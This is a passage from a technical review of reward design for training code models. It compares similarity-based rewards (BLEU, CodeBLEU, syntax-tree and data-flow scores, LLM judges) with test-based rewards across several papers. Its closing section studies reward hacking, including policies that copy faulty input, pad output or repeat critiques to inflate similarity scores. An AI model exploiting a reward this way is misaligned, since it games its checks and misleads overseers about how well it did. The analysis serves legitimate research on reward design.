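Wang and colleagues concluded that the judge is the better reward. Because the cut-off helped the lexical reward, they also concluded that lexical scores below 0.5 are unreliable, while the judge's low scores are still informative. Both conclusions are plausible, but the differences are tiny. The judge without a cut-off beats the lexical reward with a cut-off by 0.2 points (one issue out of 500) when the model has the correct files and by 0.7 points (three or four issues) when it doesn't. Adding the cut-off improved the lexical reward's results by 0.2 and 0.4 points in the same two settings.

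In another experiment, they kept the judge as the reward and varied the maximum length of the training prompts from 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. When given the correct files, the resulting models scored between 42.8% and 44.1%, a spread of 1.3 points. The four rewards in the table differ by only 0.4 points in the same test, so changing the prompt length moved the scores more than changing the reward did. The reward ablation therefore supports the claim that every version of the reward helped a little, but it doesn't establish how the versions rank.

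Every reward helped more when the model worked with files found by search (2.4 to 3.5 points) than when it was given the correct files (0.9 to 1.3 points). Search results include files that need no change, so the model must first work out where the bug is. The training prompts also included irrelevant files, so much of what the models learned may have been how to find the right place to edit. Rewarding similarity to the merged patch is well suited to teaching this, because a patch to the wrong file will share little with the merged one.

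In the search condition, the average solve rate per attempt rose by 2.4 points for the model trained on the lexical reward without a cut-off, but the share of issues it solved at least once in four attempts fell slightly, from 54.4% to 54.0%. The model became more consistent on issues it could already sometimes solve, with no sign that it could solve a wider range.

### The case for comparing patches

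The best argument for patch similarity is still that it needs no runnable environment. Tests usually run in a *container*, an isolated package of a project and its dependencies. Wang and colleagues argued that the burden of managing many containers had limited earlier work to about 10,000 distinct tasks. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) agrees that containers' server requirements exclude researchers without the infrastructure, but it maintains that executable environments "remain essential".

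Running even simple programs takes a lot of compute at the scale of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's follow-up report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), describes training on competitive programming, where each answer is a short program with no repository around it. Checking the 2,048 programs from one training step took 427 seconds on 384 processor cores, or about 80 core-seconds per program. SequenceMatcher needs a tiny fraction of that for a typical patch. NVIDIA's reward uses a judge with 72 billion parameters, which needs far more compute than SequenceMatcher, so it saves less compute but still avoids the setup that execution requires.

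A similarity score can also separate attempts that get the same test result. *SWE-RM*, which trains a judge for software agents, points out that test results often cannot distinguish between two attempts that both fail or both succeed. Among failed attempts, a similarity reward favours the one that found the right function and changed roughly the right lines.

The small number of tasks used in these runs weakens the argument from scale. SWE-RL trained for 1,600 steps of 32 issues, which is at most 51,200 issues out of 11 million pull requests. NVIDIA's 14B model trained on repair for 120 steps of 128 prompts, at most 15,360 in all, and its 8B models trained for half as many steps. These totals are not far above the 10,000 tasks to which containers had supposedly limited training. Neither result depended on training with millions of examples, though a large pool does let researchers pick varied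 tasks of suitable difficulty, and future runs may be longer.

### What Meta and NVIDIA did next

Meta changed its reward within the year. *CWM* (2025), a September report from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, whose members include Wei, describes a model with 32 billion parameters that works as an agent. It explores a repository, runs commands and edits files over as many as 128 turns before it submits a patch. By then the team had built more than 35,000 containers of working repositories, and it used 12,600 distinct tasks to train the model on software issues. The reward put tests first and kept similarity as a fallback:

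$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all hidden tests pass} \\ 0 & \text{if a test fails and similarity exceeds } 0.5 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose four patches all fail and have similarities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1. CWM's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so for rollouts of equal length the advantages are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training therefore favors the two patches closer to the reference, even though neither works.

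The team said they kept similarity because it encourages the model to locate the bug precisely and gives it something to learn from on issues it cannot yet solve. An early ablation favoured the combination. The team replaced SWE-RL's continuous score with a threshold because rewarding patches with low similarity had made training less stable.

This design fixes the worst fault of SWE-RL's reward. A patch that passes the tests now always outranks one that fails, however closely the failing patch resembles the reference. Resemblance affects the reward only among failing patches, but it can still do harm there, because a correct patch that fails a faulty test gets −1 if it also looks unlike the developer's.

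*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) dropped similarity from the reward altogether. One model plays two roles. In the first, it breaks a working repository and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. In the second, it receives the missing test requirements and has to repair the code. A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. This training improved a version of CWM that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems. It also beat training on human-written issues, which used tests as the reward too.

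The original repository, before the model broke it, could serve as a reference, so a lack of reference code cannot explain the change. Wei, Sun and colleagues don't discuss why they left similarity out, but their broader argument gives a reason to avoid it. They complain that agents trained on human data mostly learn to "replay and refine" what developers did, when the aim is for agents to discover their own solutions. Rewarding a model for resembling a developer's patch encourages that replay.

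NVIDIA kept the judge for longer because most of its earlier repair data had no containers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reused that data and had a newer model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the patches. It excluded issues on which no rollout scored above 0.5, because they made training unstable. This stage raised the model's SWE-bench Verified score from 41.9% to 44.3% when it worked from files found by search, and from 49.8% to 50.8% when it worked as an agent. A further stage trained the agent in working repositories, with rewards from compiling the code and running its tests.

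Other NVIDIA models from 2026 use tests for this kind of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) starts a container for every rollout, lets the agent work in it and runs the project's tests to give a pass/fail reward. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the same method in the final stage of training its software-engineering specialist.

The move to agents largely explains the change. SWE-RL's model read some files and wrote a patch, so training would have needed a container only to calculate the reward. An agent runs commands and tests as it works, so it needs a container anyway. Running hidden tests at the end then adds fairly little work, so patch similarity no longer saves much.

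Some issues are still too hard for the model to solve even once, and both companies found other ways to reduce this problem. The CWM team added the hidden tests to the prompts for these issues as hints, which raised the success rate from 0% to about 30%, and removed these hints later in training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* discarded 90% of the issues that an earlier version of the model had failed on every attempt, and sampled 64 rollouts for each remaining issue. If a model solves an issue 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 56% with 16 rollouts and 96% with 64.

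## Training on syntax-tree and data-flow similarity

SWE-RL gives a working patch a lower reward if its text differs from the developer's. Other researchers have tried to avoid this by comparing the structure of programs, usually their syntax trees and sometimes their data flow. Most of the models they trained improved, but much of the improvement was in writing code that parses or compiles. Few experiments isolate the structural part of the reward. In those that do, its effect ranges from a gain of almost ten percentage points to a small loss.

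### VeriSeek and the order of statements

Comparing structure makes sense for hardware design because the order of statements in a Verilog module often makes no difference. Wang, Yao and colleagues show two equivalent modules that set a parity signal, a flag, an output and a register in different orders. A reward that compares tokens in sequence would push a model towards whichever order the reference uses.

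VeriSeek's reward multiplies tree similarity by 10, and its penalties of −5 and −10 for invalid output are large compared with the resulting differences. A design that parses with a similarity of 0.5 receives 5, which is 10 more than one that does not parse. Raising the similarity from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 1.

The starting model had 6.7 billion parameters and had already been trained on Verilog, C and C++ code. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues collected about 800 specifications, each paired with a reference design, from OpenCores, a public library of hardware projects. They used PPO, which predates GRPO, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Training took about a day on eight GPUs.

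They then tested the model on two benchmarks that simulate each design with a *testbench*, a program that feeds signals into the circuit and checks its outputs.

| Benchmark | Stage | Compiles | Works, one attempt | Works at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM2.0 | Before | 72.5% | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| RTLLM2.0 | After | 73.5% | 31.9% | 54.2% |
| VerilogEval | Before | 76.3% | 58.4% | 68.5% |
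| VerilogEval | After | 85.1% | 61.6% | 76.9% |

RTLLM2.0 has only 50 tasks, so the 1.8-point gain on a single attempt is less than one task. On VerilogEval, the share of designs that compile rose by 8.8 points, but the share that work rose by only 3.2. Among designs that compiled, the proportion that worked fell from 77% to 72%. The large penalties for invalid code would produce roughly this pattern, with validity improving more than correctness.

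The penalties cannot be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues trained another version with the same settings but compared the branches of the two trees in the order they appeared. Its single-attempt score on RTLLM2.0 was 27.5%, lower than before reinforcement learning, and its compile rate also fell. Ignoring order therefore raised the score by 4.4 points, or about two tasks. This supports ignoring order when comparing trees, but it doesn't show that comparing trees is better than comparing text, because they didn't train a version on a text score such as BLEU.

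After training to imitate the 800 reference designs, the model solved 33.1% of tasks on a single attempt, slightly more than the 31.9% it solved after reinforcement learning. But the imitating model solved only 46.1% of tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 54.2% for the reinforcement learning model. Imitation seems to have made its answers less varied. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation did not help on either measure.

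The pass rate also rose only until about step 50, then fell as training on the same reward continued towards step 150. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between the reward and what the benchmark measures, and say that comparing syntax trees cannot fully capture what a specification requires.

### Adding a testbench to the tree score

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VeriReason*, kept a tree score but made it secondary to working hardware. Their reward is

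$$R = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the design passes the testbench} \\ 0.1 + \text{tree score} & \text{if it only parses} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tree score compares the two designs by category, such as modules and ports. A design scores higher for containing the reference's elements in a similar order and loses some credit for elements the reference lacks. The score's stated range is 0 to 1, so a design that fails can earn at most 1.1.

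This corrects two faults of VeriSeek's reward. A failing design never scores higher than a working one, and a working design earns 2 however little it resembles the reference. Resemblance still affects training when designs fail. Suppose one of four designs passes, two fail with tree scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the last does not parse. Their rewards are 2, 1, 0.4 and 0, and GRPO gives them advantages of 1.53, 0.20, −0.60 and −1.13. The failing design that closely resembles the reference has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely even though the group contains a working design.

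The tree score also influenced which tasks the model trained on. The team generated eight designs per task and kept tasks whose average reward was between 0.3 and 1.8, provided the rewards varied enough. With the testbench alone, a task that no attempt solved would average 0 and be dropped, but the tree score let some of those tasks stay.

Four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters went through this training after learning from worked examples. Reinforcement learning raised their single-attempt scores by 4.0 to 10.2 points on VerilogEval's machine-written specifications and by 1.9 to 5.7 points on the human-written ones. The largest Qwen model went from 63.4% to 69.8% on the first set and from 43.4% to 47.9% on the second. These gains are larger than VeriSeek's, but the starting models and training data were different. No reinforcement learning run omitted the tree score, so all of the gain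 could have come from the testbench.

*ChipSeek* (2025) uses reference designs without rewarding resemblance. A design earns credit for compiling, then for passing every test, then for being convertible into a physical circuit. The reward compares the design with the reference only after these steps, on power, delay and area. For each quantity, the reward is the reference's value divided by the new design's, so a circuit with half the reference's area scores 2 for area, however its code is arranged. The model therefore has a reason to improve on the reference, whereas a syntax-tree score is highest when the code matches it.

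### Structure as an addition to tests

PPOCoder, which Shojaee and colleagues built in 2023, is the main early example for ordinary software. Its reward adds three scores with equal weight, along with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$R = R_{\text{run}} + R_{\text{tree}} + R_{\text{flow}}$$

When tests are available, $R_{\text{run}}$ is 1 if the code passes all of them, −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile. Without tests, it is 1 if the code compiles and −1 otherwise. The other two scores are the tree match and the data-flow match, each between 0 and 1.

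Adding the scores allows resemblance to outweigh correctness. A program that fails a test but fully matches the reference's syntax tree and data flow earns −0.3 + 1 + 1 = 1.7. A program that passes every test but matches only 30% of each earns 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. VeriReason's reward prevents a failing program from outscoring a passing one.

Even so, PPOCoder provides the strongest evidence for structural rewards. Shojaee and colleagues trained versions of a small model, CodeT5, on programming problems with tests, then evaluated them on MBPP, a separate set of short Python exercises. The last column of the table below is the pass rate divided by the compile rate.

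| Reward | Compiles | Passes tests | Passes, among programs that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.1% | 3.4% | 7% |
| Tests and compiler | 71.2% | 16.4% | 23% |
| With tree match | 90.2% | 18.3% | 20% |
| With data-flow match | 75.4% | 21.2% | 28% |
| With both | 96.5% | 26.1% | 27% |

The two structural scores together added 9.7 points to the pass rate, apparently in different ways. The tree match mostly helped the model write code that compiles, and the pass rate among compiling programs fell slightly. Data flow barely changed the compile rate but raised the pass rate by 4.8 points. This suggests that data flow carries some information about logic that the tree lacks.

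Extra reward signals had room to help because the model's programs must rarely have passed all the tests in training. Before reinforcement learning, it solved only 1.3% of the test problems in APPS, its training collection, on a first attempt. Training with PPOCoder raised this to 1.74%, but CodeRL, an earlier system that also learned from tests, had reached 1.71% with the same base model. The structural scores therefore brought no visible advantage over CodeRL on problems like those used in training. PPOCoder did better than CodeRL on MBPP, but Shojaee and colleagues credit a different training method, not the structural scores.

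They also trained the model to translate programs between languages. The training data had no tests, so the reward depended on whether the translation compiled and on the structural scores. On a separate benchmark with tests, the share of correct translations rose from 31.9% to 56.3%, mostly because compilation errors fell from 43.2% to 13.3% of translations. Among translations that compiled, the share that were correct also rose, from about 56% to 65%, so the model learned more than valid syntax. Translation suits a structural reward unusually well because the source program fixes the algorithm, so a correct translation will often have much the same structure as the reference.

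Later models pass tests far more often, so a structural score has less to add. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) combined unit tests with a data-flow match and raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's MBPP score from 46.0% to 65.3%. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't separate the effect of data flow from that of the tests.

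Wang, Li and Cheng (2026), in *DHRCL*, did separate them. Their reward combines the share of tests passed with scores for valid syntax, running without errors and tree similarity. Training has three stages, which emphasise syntax, then execution, then tests and structure. The tree score is based on edit distance, with variables renamed consistently and operators kept. If a problem has several verified solutions, the score uses the closest one. This comparison reduces the penalty for choosing a different valid approach, but only if one of the verified solutions already uses that approach.

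With an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the tree score raised the average pass rate over six benchmarks from 49.7% to 50.3%. Each figure is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and all six benchmarks improved by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The effect is probably real but small. Adding syntax and execution scores to a reward based on tests alone had already raised the pass rate by 1.3 points. Tree similarity to the reference rose more clearly, from 0.62 to 0.68, and Wang, Li and Cheng regard that as the main effect. They describe the tree score as a weak structural guide and not a measure of equivalence.

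With the tree score, the model also needed about 17% fewer training steps to reach a fixed level of performance. A plausible reason is that the share of rollout groups with almost identical rewards fell from 26% to 20%, since the model learns almost nothing from such groups under GRPO.

The reward can still rank a less correct program above a more correct one, as PPOCoder's can. In the last stage, the tree score has the same weight as the share of tests passed. Among programs that parse and run, one that passes half its tests and matches the reference perfectly gets a higher reward than one that passes every test with a similarity of 0.4. Masud and colleagues classify PPOCoder's similarity scores as "structural shaping" and advise basing the reward on execution whenever tests are available.

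### Repairing security flaws without tests

Yang and colleagues had no such tests when they built SeCuRepair, because large collections of security fixes rarely include working build environments. They also rejected language models as judges, citing evidence that such models often fail to tell vulnerable code from its patched version. Their reward therefore uses only resemblance scores.

An example in the SeCuRepair paper shows the kind of patch its structural reward was meant to credit. A function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow used a pointer without checking whether it was null, which could crash the program. The developer's patch compared the pointer with `nullptr`, while SeCuRepair's patch used the shorter test `!descr->fields`. Both patches return an error before the program can use a null pointer. An exact-match reward would give SeCuRepair's patch no credit, but a structural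 reward can give it partial credit.

SeCuRepair started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked explanations and patches written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning began with fixes that change one or two places in a function and gradually added more complicated ones. On BigVul, a collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities, Yang and colleagues report that the average CodeBLEU score rose from 29.62 to 36.13. On a second set, from projects the model had not trained on, it rose from 25.92 to 31.27.

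These gains show that the model's patches became more like the developers' patches, including in unfamiliar projects. They are weak evidence that it fixed more vulnerabilities, because CodeBLEU shares three of the reward's four scores (BLEU, the tree match and the data-flow match) and no tests checked the patches. The comparison between rewards has the same problem. Replacing a reward based only on BLEU with the full version improved CodeBLEU by a relative 7.67%, but a model trained on most of CodeBLEU's components should score better on CodeBLEU.

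Yang and colleagues also asked four people with experience in software security to rate 309 patches from each system. The raters compared each patch with the developer's and judged how well it preserved the meaning, from 1 (no similarity) to 5 (identical meaning). Yang and colleagues counted a patch rated 3 or more as a "workable draft". SeCuRepair produced workable drafts in 58% of cases and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in 50%.

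However, a rating of 3 includes incomplete fixes, which may leave the vulnerability open to attack. Only ratings of 4 and 5 mean that a patch is nearly or fully correct. SeCuRepair had 55 such patches (18%) and GPT-4o had 50 (16%), so most of SeCuRepair's lead comes from partial fixes. These can save a developer time, which is the use Yang and colleagues have in mind, but they don't show that the reward teaches a model to close security holes.

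SeCuRepair was less sensitive to variable names than VulMaster, an older system that learned by imitating patches. When Yang and colleagues replaced a local variable's name with a random string, CodeBLEU fell by 3.39% for SeCuRepair and 14.75% for VulMaster. The reward may not be the reason, because the two systems use different base models and SeCuRepair also learned from a larger model's explanations.

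### Five rewards for diffusion models

A direct comparison of similarity with other rewards came in May 2026, when Ouyang and colleagues trained two *diffusion* language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. Most language models write one token after another. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, so it can settle the end of a program before the middle. Each run used one of five rewards:

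- **Format** gives 1 if the output contains code that a program can extract.
- **Syntax** gives 1 if the extracted code parses.
- **Static checking** uses the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and poor style without running the program.
- **Similarity** compares the code's tokens and tree features with those of the reference.
- **Tests** gives the share of tests that the code passes.

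All the runs used the same settings, with ten rollouts per problem and a single random seed. Ouyang and colleagues then evaluated each model on HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short exercises, and on the harder LiveCodeBench. Under the strict scoring rule they describe, the model writes three solutions to each problem and gets credit only if all three pass every test. A model that solved a problem 90% of the time would earn credit 73% of the time if its attempts were independent.

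Some of the published scores don't fit this rule. HumanEval has 164 problems, and no whole number of problems out of 164 gives 53.9% or 65.7%. Both figures fit an average over three separate solutions per problem, so the table may show ordinary success rates. That would change how to read the absolute scores, but the rewards would still be comparable with each other.

| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
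|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder | Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| DiffuCoder | Static checking | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| DiffuCoder | Syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| DiffuCoder | Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Dream-Coder | Tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder | Similarity | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Dream-Coder | Static checking | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
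| Dream-Coder | Syntax | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Dream-Coder | Format | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |

DiffuCoder scores 65.7% on HumanEval when trained with the similarity reward, 11.8 points higher than with the test reward. With the format reward, which uses no reference and gives full marks to any extractable code, right or wrong, it scores 65.2%, a difference of less than one problem. The gain over tests therefore can't simply be credited to resemblance. On MBPP and LiveCodeBench, similarity scores slightly below tests. It beats format by 2.5 points on MBPP and trails it by 0.2 on LiveCodeBench.

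A likelier explanation for the 11.8 points is that DiffuCoder learned very little from the test reward. These runs used the hardest third of the training problems, as ranked by how often existing models solved them, and the test reward stayed near zero throughout. If each rollout has a 1% chance of a nonzero reward, all ten rollouts for a problem get zero about 90% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. DiffuCoder may therefore have changed little when trained on the test reward. Ouyang and colleagues give no scores for the models before reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell whether the similarity reward raised the HumanEval score or the test reward lowered it.

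Chance may also account for much of the difference. The format and syntax rewards are both easy to satisfy and neither measures correctness, yet DiffuCoder scored 13.2 points higher on HumanEval with the format reward than with the syntax reward. Each reward was tested in only one run, so such a large gap between two similar rewards is a reason to be cautious about the other gaps.

Similarity does somewhat better with Dream-Coder, beating format by 2.0 points on HumanEval and 1.6 on MBPP, where it has the best score of the five. On LiveCodeBench, it is 0.6 points behind format. The test reward does badly there, at 3.6%, but so does static checking, the best reward for DiffuCoder, at 4.0%.

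Ouyang and colleagues also combined rewards, which allows a cleaner test of what similarity adds. Adding similarity to a mixture of format, syntax and test rewards lowered DiffuCoder's scores on all three benchmarks, by 3.4, 2.1 and 2.3 points. It raised Dream-Coder's scores by 3.8 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP, and left its LiveCodeBench score unchanged. In the mixed runs, the total reward rose mainly because the easy parts rose, while the test score stayed low.

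Another part of the study used the reference as a hint. During training, the model received some of the reference's tokens and had to fill in the rest, while the reward still came from tests. Trained with the first half of each reference as a hint, DiffuCoder scored 68.9% on HumanEval, 61.7% on MBPP and 15.0% on LiveCodeBench, with no hints at evaluation. All three scores are higher than with the similarity reward. A trainer with both references and tests can therefore use the references to help the model succeed more often during training and use the tests to judge correctness. The results varied a lot with the kind and amount of hint, so this comparison also needs repeating.

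In these experiments, replacing tests with static checking reduced the time per rollout by only 9.4%, from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds, because generating the code took far longer than testing it. The saving would be larger for software that is slow to build.

The best evidence for similarity in this study comes from easy problems. When Ouyang and colleagues trained on the easiest third of the data, similarity gave the highest HumanEval score of any single reward, at 63.2%. Similarity reached 65.7% after training on hard problems, so this result doesn't mean that easy data trains a better model. A shortage of passing rollouts is a less convincing explanation for similarity's lead here, since existing models solve these problems more often. Easy exercises tend to have short, conventional solutions, so a correct program is more likely to look like the reference. This may also explain why PPOCoder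 did well at translation, where the source program leaves few natural ways to write the answer.

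## Where similarity and correctness come apart, and how models exploit it

A direct way to test whether a similarity score tracks correctness is to score finished programs and compare the scores with what the programs do when they run. Training results are a poorer test, because training also teaches the model to format its answers and write code that parses. Studies that score finished programs find that similarity scores are fairly good at telling apart solutions to different problems, but much worse at telling a correct program from a slightly broken one. A reward often has to make that second distinction when it ranks several rollouts for one task.

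### Comparing scores with behaviour

According to *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's 2021 paper on its code-writing model Codex found that programs that behaved differently from the reference often had higher BLEU scores than functionally equivalent ones. "Out of the BLEU" (2022) compared six scores with developers' grades but didn't run the code. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025), Dristi and Dwyer argue that grades alone cannot show whether a score reflects behaviour, so they ran the programs.

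Dristi and Dwyer built 3,117 pairs of Python programs, each with an original and a variant. Some variants were faster versions of the original, mostly written by GPT-4, which look different but should behave the same. The others came from a tool that makes small edits, such as deleting an operator, which usually break the program. They ran both programs in each pair on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. On average, the faster versions matched the original on 98.5% of inputs and the edited ones on 9.3%.

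One experiment scored three sets of 100 program pairs: equivalent programs, solutions to different problems, and programs paired with broken copies whose output differed on every input tried. The table shows the average scores over ten repetitions.

| Score | Equivalent programs | Different problems | Broken copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
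| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

CrystalBLEU is a version of BLEU that ignores the most common runs of tokens. CodeBERTScore compares embeddings, and CodeScore comes from a language model trained on execution results. All four scores rank the broken copies highest, followed by equivalent programs and then solutions to different problems. CrystalBLEU is the best of the four at detecting unrelated programs but the worst at detecting broken ones.

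Dristi and Dwyer also scored 1,000 pairs of equivalent programs and checked whether the scores depended on how alike the programs looked. A score that reflected only behaviour would not depend on appearance. The rank correlation between score and visible similarity, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore.

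These cases are deliberately hard. The equivalent programs were substantially rewritten, while the broken ones were almost identical to the original. A policy's wrong answers are seldom one edit away from the reference. CodeBLEU is also more reliable when the rewriting is milder. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applied changes that were meant to preserve behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. CodeBLEU's syntax score stayed above 0.9 for about 77% of the types of change, and its data-flow score did so for 89%. The larger problem is correct programs that take a different approach from the reference.

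*CONCUR* (2026) tested Java programs that models wrote for 115 tasks. Each task requires several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Such a program may fail only when its threads run in a particular order, so the study used a tool that explores many possible orders and looks for errors. It then compared the results with the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU for 23 models.

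Across models, CodeBLEU tracks correctness better than the individual mismatches suggest. The four models with the most correct programs also had the four highest CodeBLEU scores, and the rank correlation between similarity and correctness across all 23 models, calculated from the published results, is about 0.64. But CodeBLEU ranked some models badly. Zephyr 7B solved 3.5% of the tasks and scored 0.53, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 49.6% and scored 0.51. A reward has to rank individual programs, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped substantially.

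In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker relationship between similarity and correctness when a model translated machine code into a higher-level form. They generated 1,024 C programs, had the model translate the compiled versions, compiled its output and compared the result with the original machine code. Without compiler optimisation, the average CodeBLEU score was 0.84 for the 338 translations that behaved correctly and 0.85 for the 228 that did not. With heavy optimisation, the averages were 0.80 and 0.75, and the correlation between score and correctness was 0.35. CodeBLEU may track correctness somewhat better on ordinary source code, because a compiler can change a program's form a great deal.

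### Whether embeddings do better

Learned embeddings might avoid some of these problems, because a neural network can place two different-looking solutions close together. They would also have to place a program far from a buggy copy of it. Kapoor and Khan (2026) tested this in *ExecRetrieval* with 939 Python tasks. Each task had a description, one correct program and, in all but one case, four versions of that program, each broken by a single edit. The embedding model had to rank the programs by how well they matched the description.

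The best system ranked a correct program first for 33.1% of the tasks, compared with 20% for choosing at random among the five versions. The leading systems scored the correct program below at least one broken version in 67% to 78% of cases, compared with 80% by chance. Yet for every task, the best system placed a correct program in its top ten out of 4,694 programs. It reliably found programs written for the right task but was not much better than chance at picking the ones that worked.

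This test compares code with a description, and a similarity reward compares code with other code, so the percentages don't apply directly. But code comparisons seem to have the same weakness. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes a study by Nikiema and colleagues in which embedding scores did poorly when small changes to a program's text altered its behaviour.

A better embedding model may not solve the problem. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 embedding models and found that those that kept more information about a program's style and structure tended to be worse at recognising different programs with the same purpose. Hand-written formulas have a similar trade-off.

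### Copying the input

A gap between score and correctness matters most when a policy can easily produce wrong answers that score well. The policy might return its input unchanged, pad its answer, imitate the look of reference code or recite a reference from memory. The evidence that models learn to do these things is much stronger for some than for others.

The clearest example of an available exploit is in the bug-fixing task from *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of benchmarks by Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021). A model receives a faulty Java function and has to write the corrected one. Lu and colleagues tested three trained models and a baseline that returned the faulty function unchanged. The table gives BLEU, from 0 to 100, and the share of answers that exactly matched the developer's fix.

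| Method | Short functions: BLEU | Short: exact fixes | Medium functions: BLEU | Medium: exact fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the faulty code | 78.06 | 0% | 90.91 | 0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

Copying the buggy code unchanged fixes nothing, but on short functions (up to 50 tokens) it has a higher BLEU score than any of the trained models. On medium functions (51 to 100 tokens), only CodeBERT beats it, by 0.16 points. Lu and colleagues used exact matches with the developer's fix as the main measure for this task, so copying could not win their benchmark, but it would do very well under a reward based on BLEU. Exact matching probably understates how many bugs the models fixed, since it rejects working fixes that differ from the developer's.

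Copying the buggy function scores well because a bug fix usually changes little of the code. Suppose a 100-token function has one wrong token in the middle. Returning it unchanged gives a BLEU score of 0.974, and making the developer's exact fix raises the score to 1. Changing a distant token instead gives 0.949, because the answer then differs from the reference in two places. The possible gain and loss are almost equal, so editing raises the average score only if the model makes the developer's exact fix more than half the time. CodeBERT's exact-fix rates were 16.4% and 5.2%.

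The distant change might be a valid fix, for instance one that corrects a value before the faulty line uses it. If three rollouts copy the function and a fourth makes this fix, GRPO gives each copy an advantage of 0.58 and the only working answer −1.73. The advantages are this large even though the BLEU scores barely differ, because GRPO normalizes the scores within each group.

Small edits that don't fix the bug also score well. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) notes that a model revising code can make a small change other than the one wanted and still get a high CodeBLEU score. Translation is much less vulnerable to this, since the output has to differ from the input. When Lu and colleagues submitted Java code unchanged as a translation into C#, it scored 18.5 BLEU, compared with 79.9 for CodeBERT.

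A trainer can remove most of the incentive to return code unchanged by comparing only the changes, as SWE-RL did, or by giving unchanged code a fixed low reward, as Nemotron-Cascade did.

The CodeXGLUE result shows that copying would be rewarded, but it isn't evidence that a model learns to copy, because the researchers did the copying themselves. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that did learn to copy, though it rewrote search queries rather than code. Its reward depended on how highly the search engine then ranked the relevant documents. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues reproduced earlier training methods, the model settled on repeating the original query, which already worked well, while many sensible rewrites did worse. They then changed the prompt and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the output was identical to the input.

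"Reward hacking", the SAGE paper's term for this, seems too strong. The model had found a safe answer and stopped exploring. It was not gaining from a flawed proxy, because the reward measured search quality, which was the actual goal. Better rewrites did exist. On one set of questions, the full system, which also supplied rewriting strategies, scored 0.696, compared with 0.663 for the original queries. Bug fixing under a BLEU reward has a similar safe answer, but in that case it is always wrong.

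### Padding the output

A model can raise its score by padding its output whenever the score gives credit for matching parts of a reference and deducts little or nothing for extra material. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this during training in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. The model compared two answers to a question, wrote critiques of them and chose the better one; again, it did not write code. Part of its reward depended on how closely its critiques matched a human's, as judged by another language model.

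The first reward was recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critiques also made. The model learned to write far too many critiques. Its training reward rose, but its results on benchmarks got worse.

They then tried F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's critiques that match the human's. Late in a longer run, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its answers became very long and its similarity reward rose, while its reward for choosing the better answer fell. Repetition could raise F1 if the judge counted each repeat as another match. The researchers then told the judge to check for repeated arguments.

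The behaviour appeared during training and raised the score while the model got worse at its task. This is good evidence of exploitation, though the paper gives no figures for the size of either effect.

Recall had also looked like the best measure beforehand. The researchers had labelled 49 sets of critiques as right or wrong and tested how well each method reproduced their labels. Recall over all the critiques, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, matched their labels 94% of the time, the highest of any combination they tried, while the equivalent F1 score matched them 86% of the time. So a measure can agree well with human labels on ordinary outputs and still be easy to exploit, because those outputs don't include the ones a policy will learn to produce.

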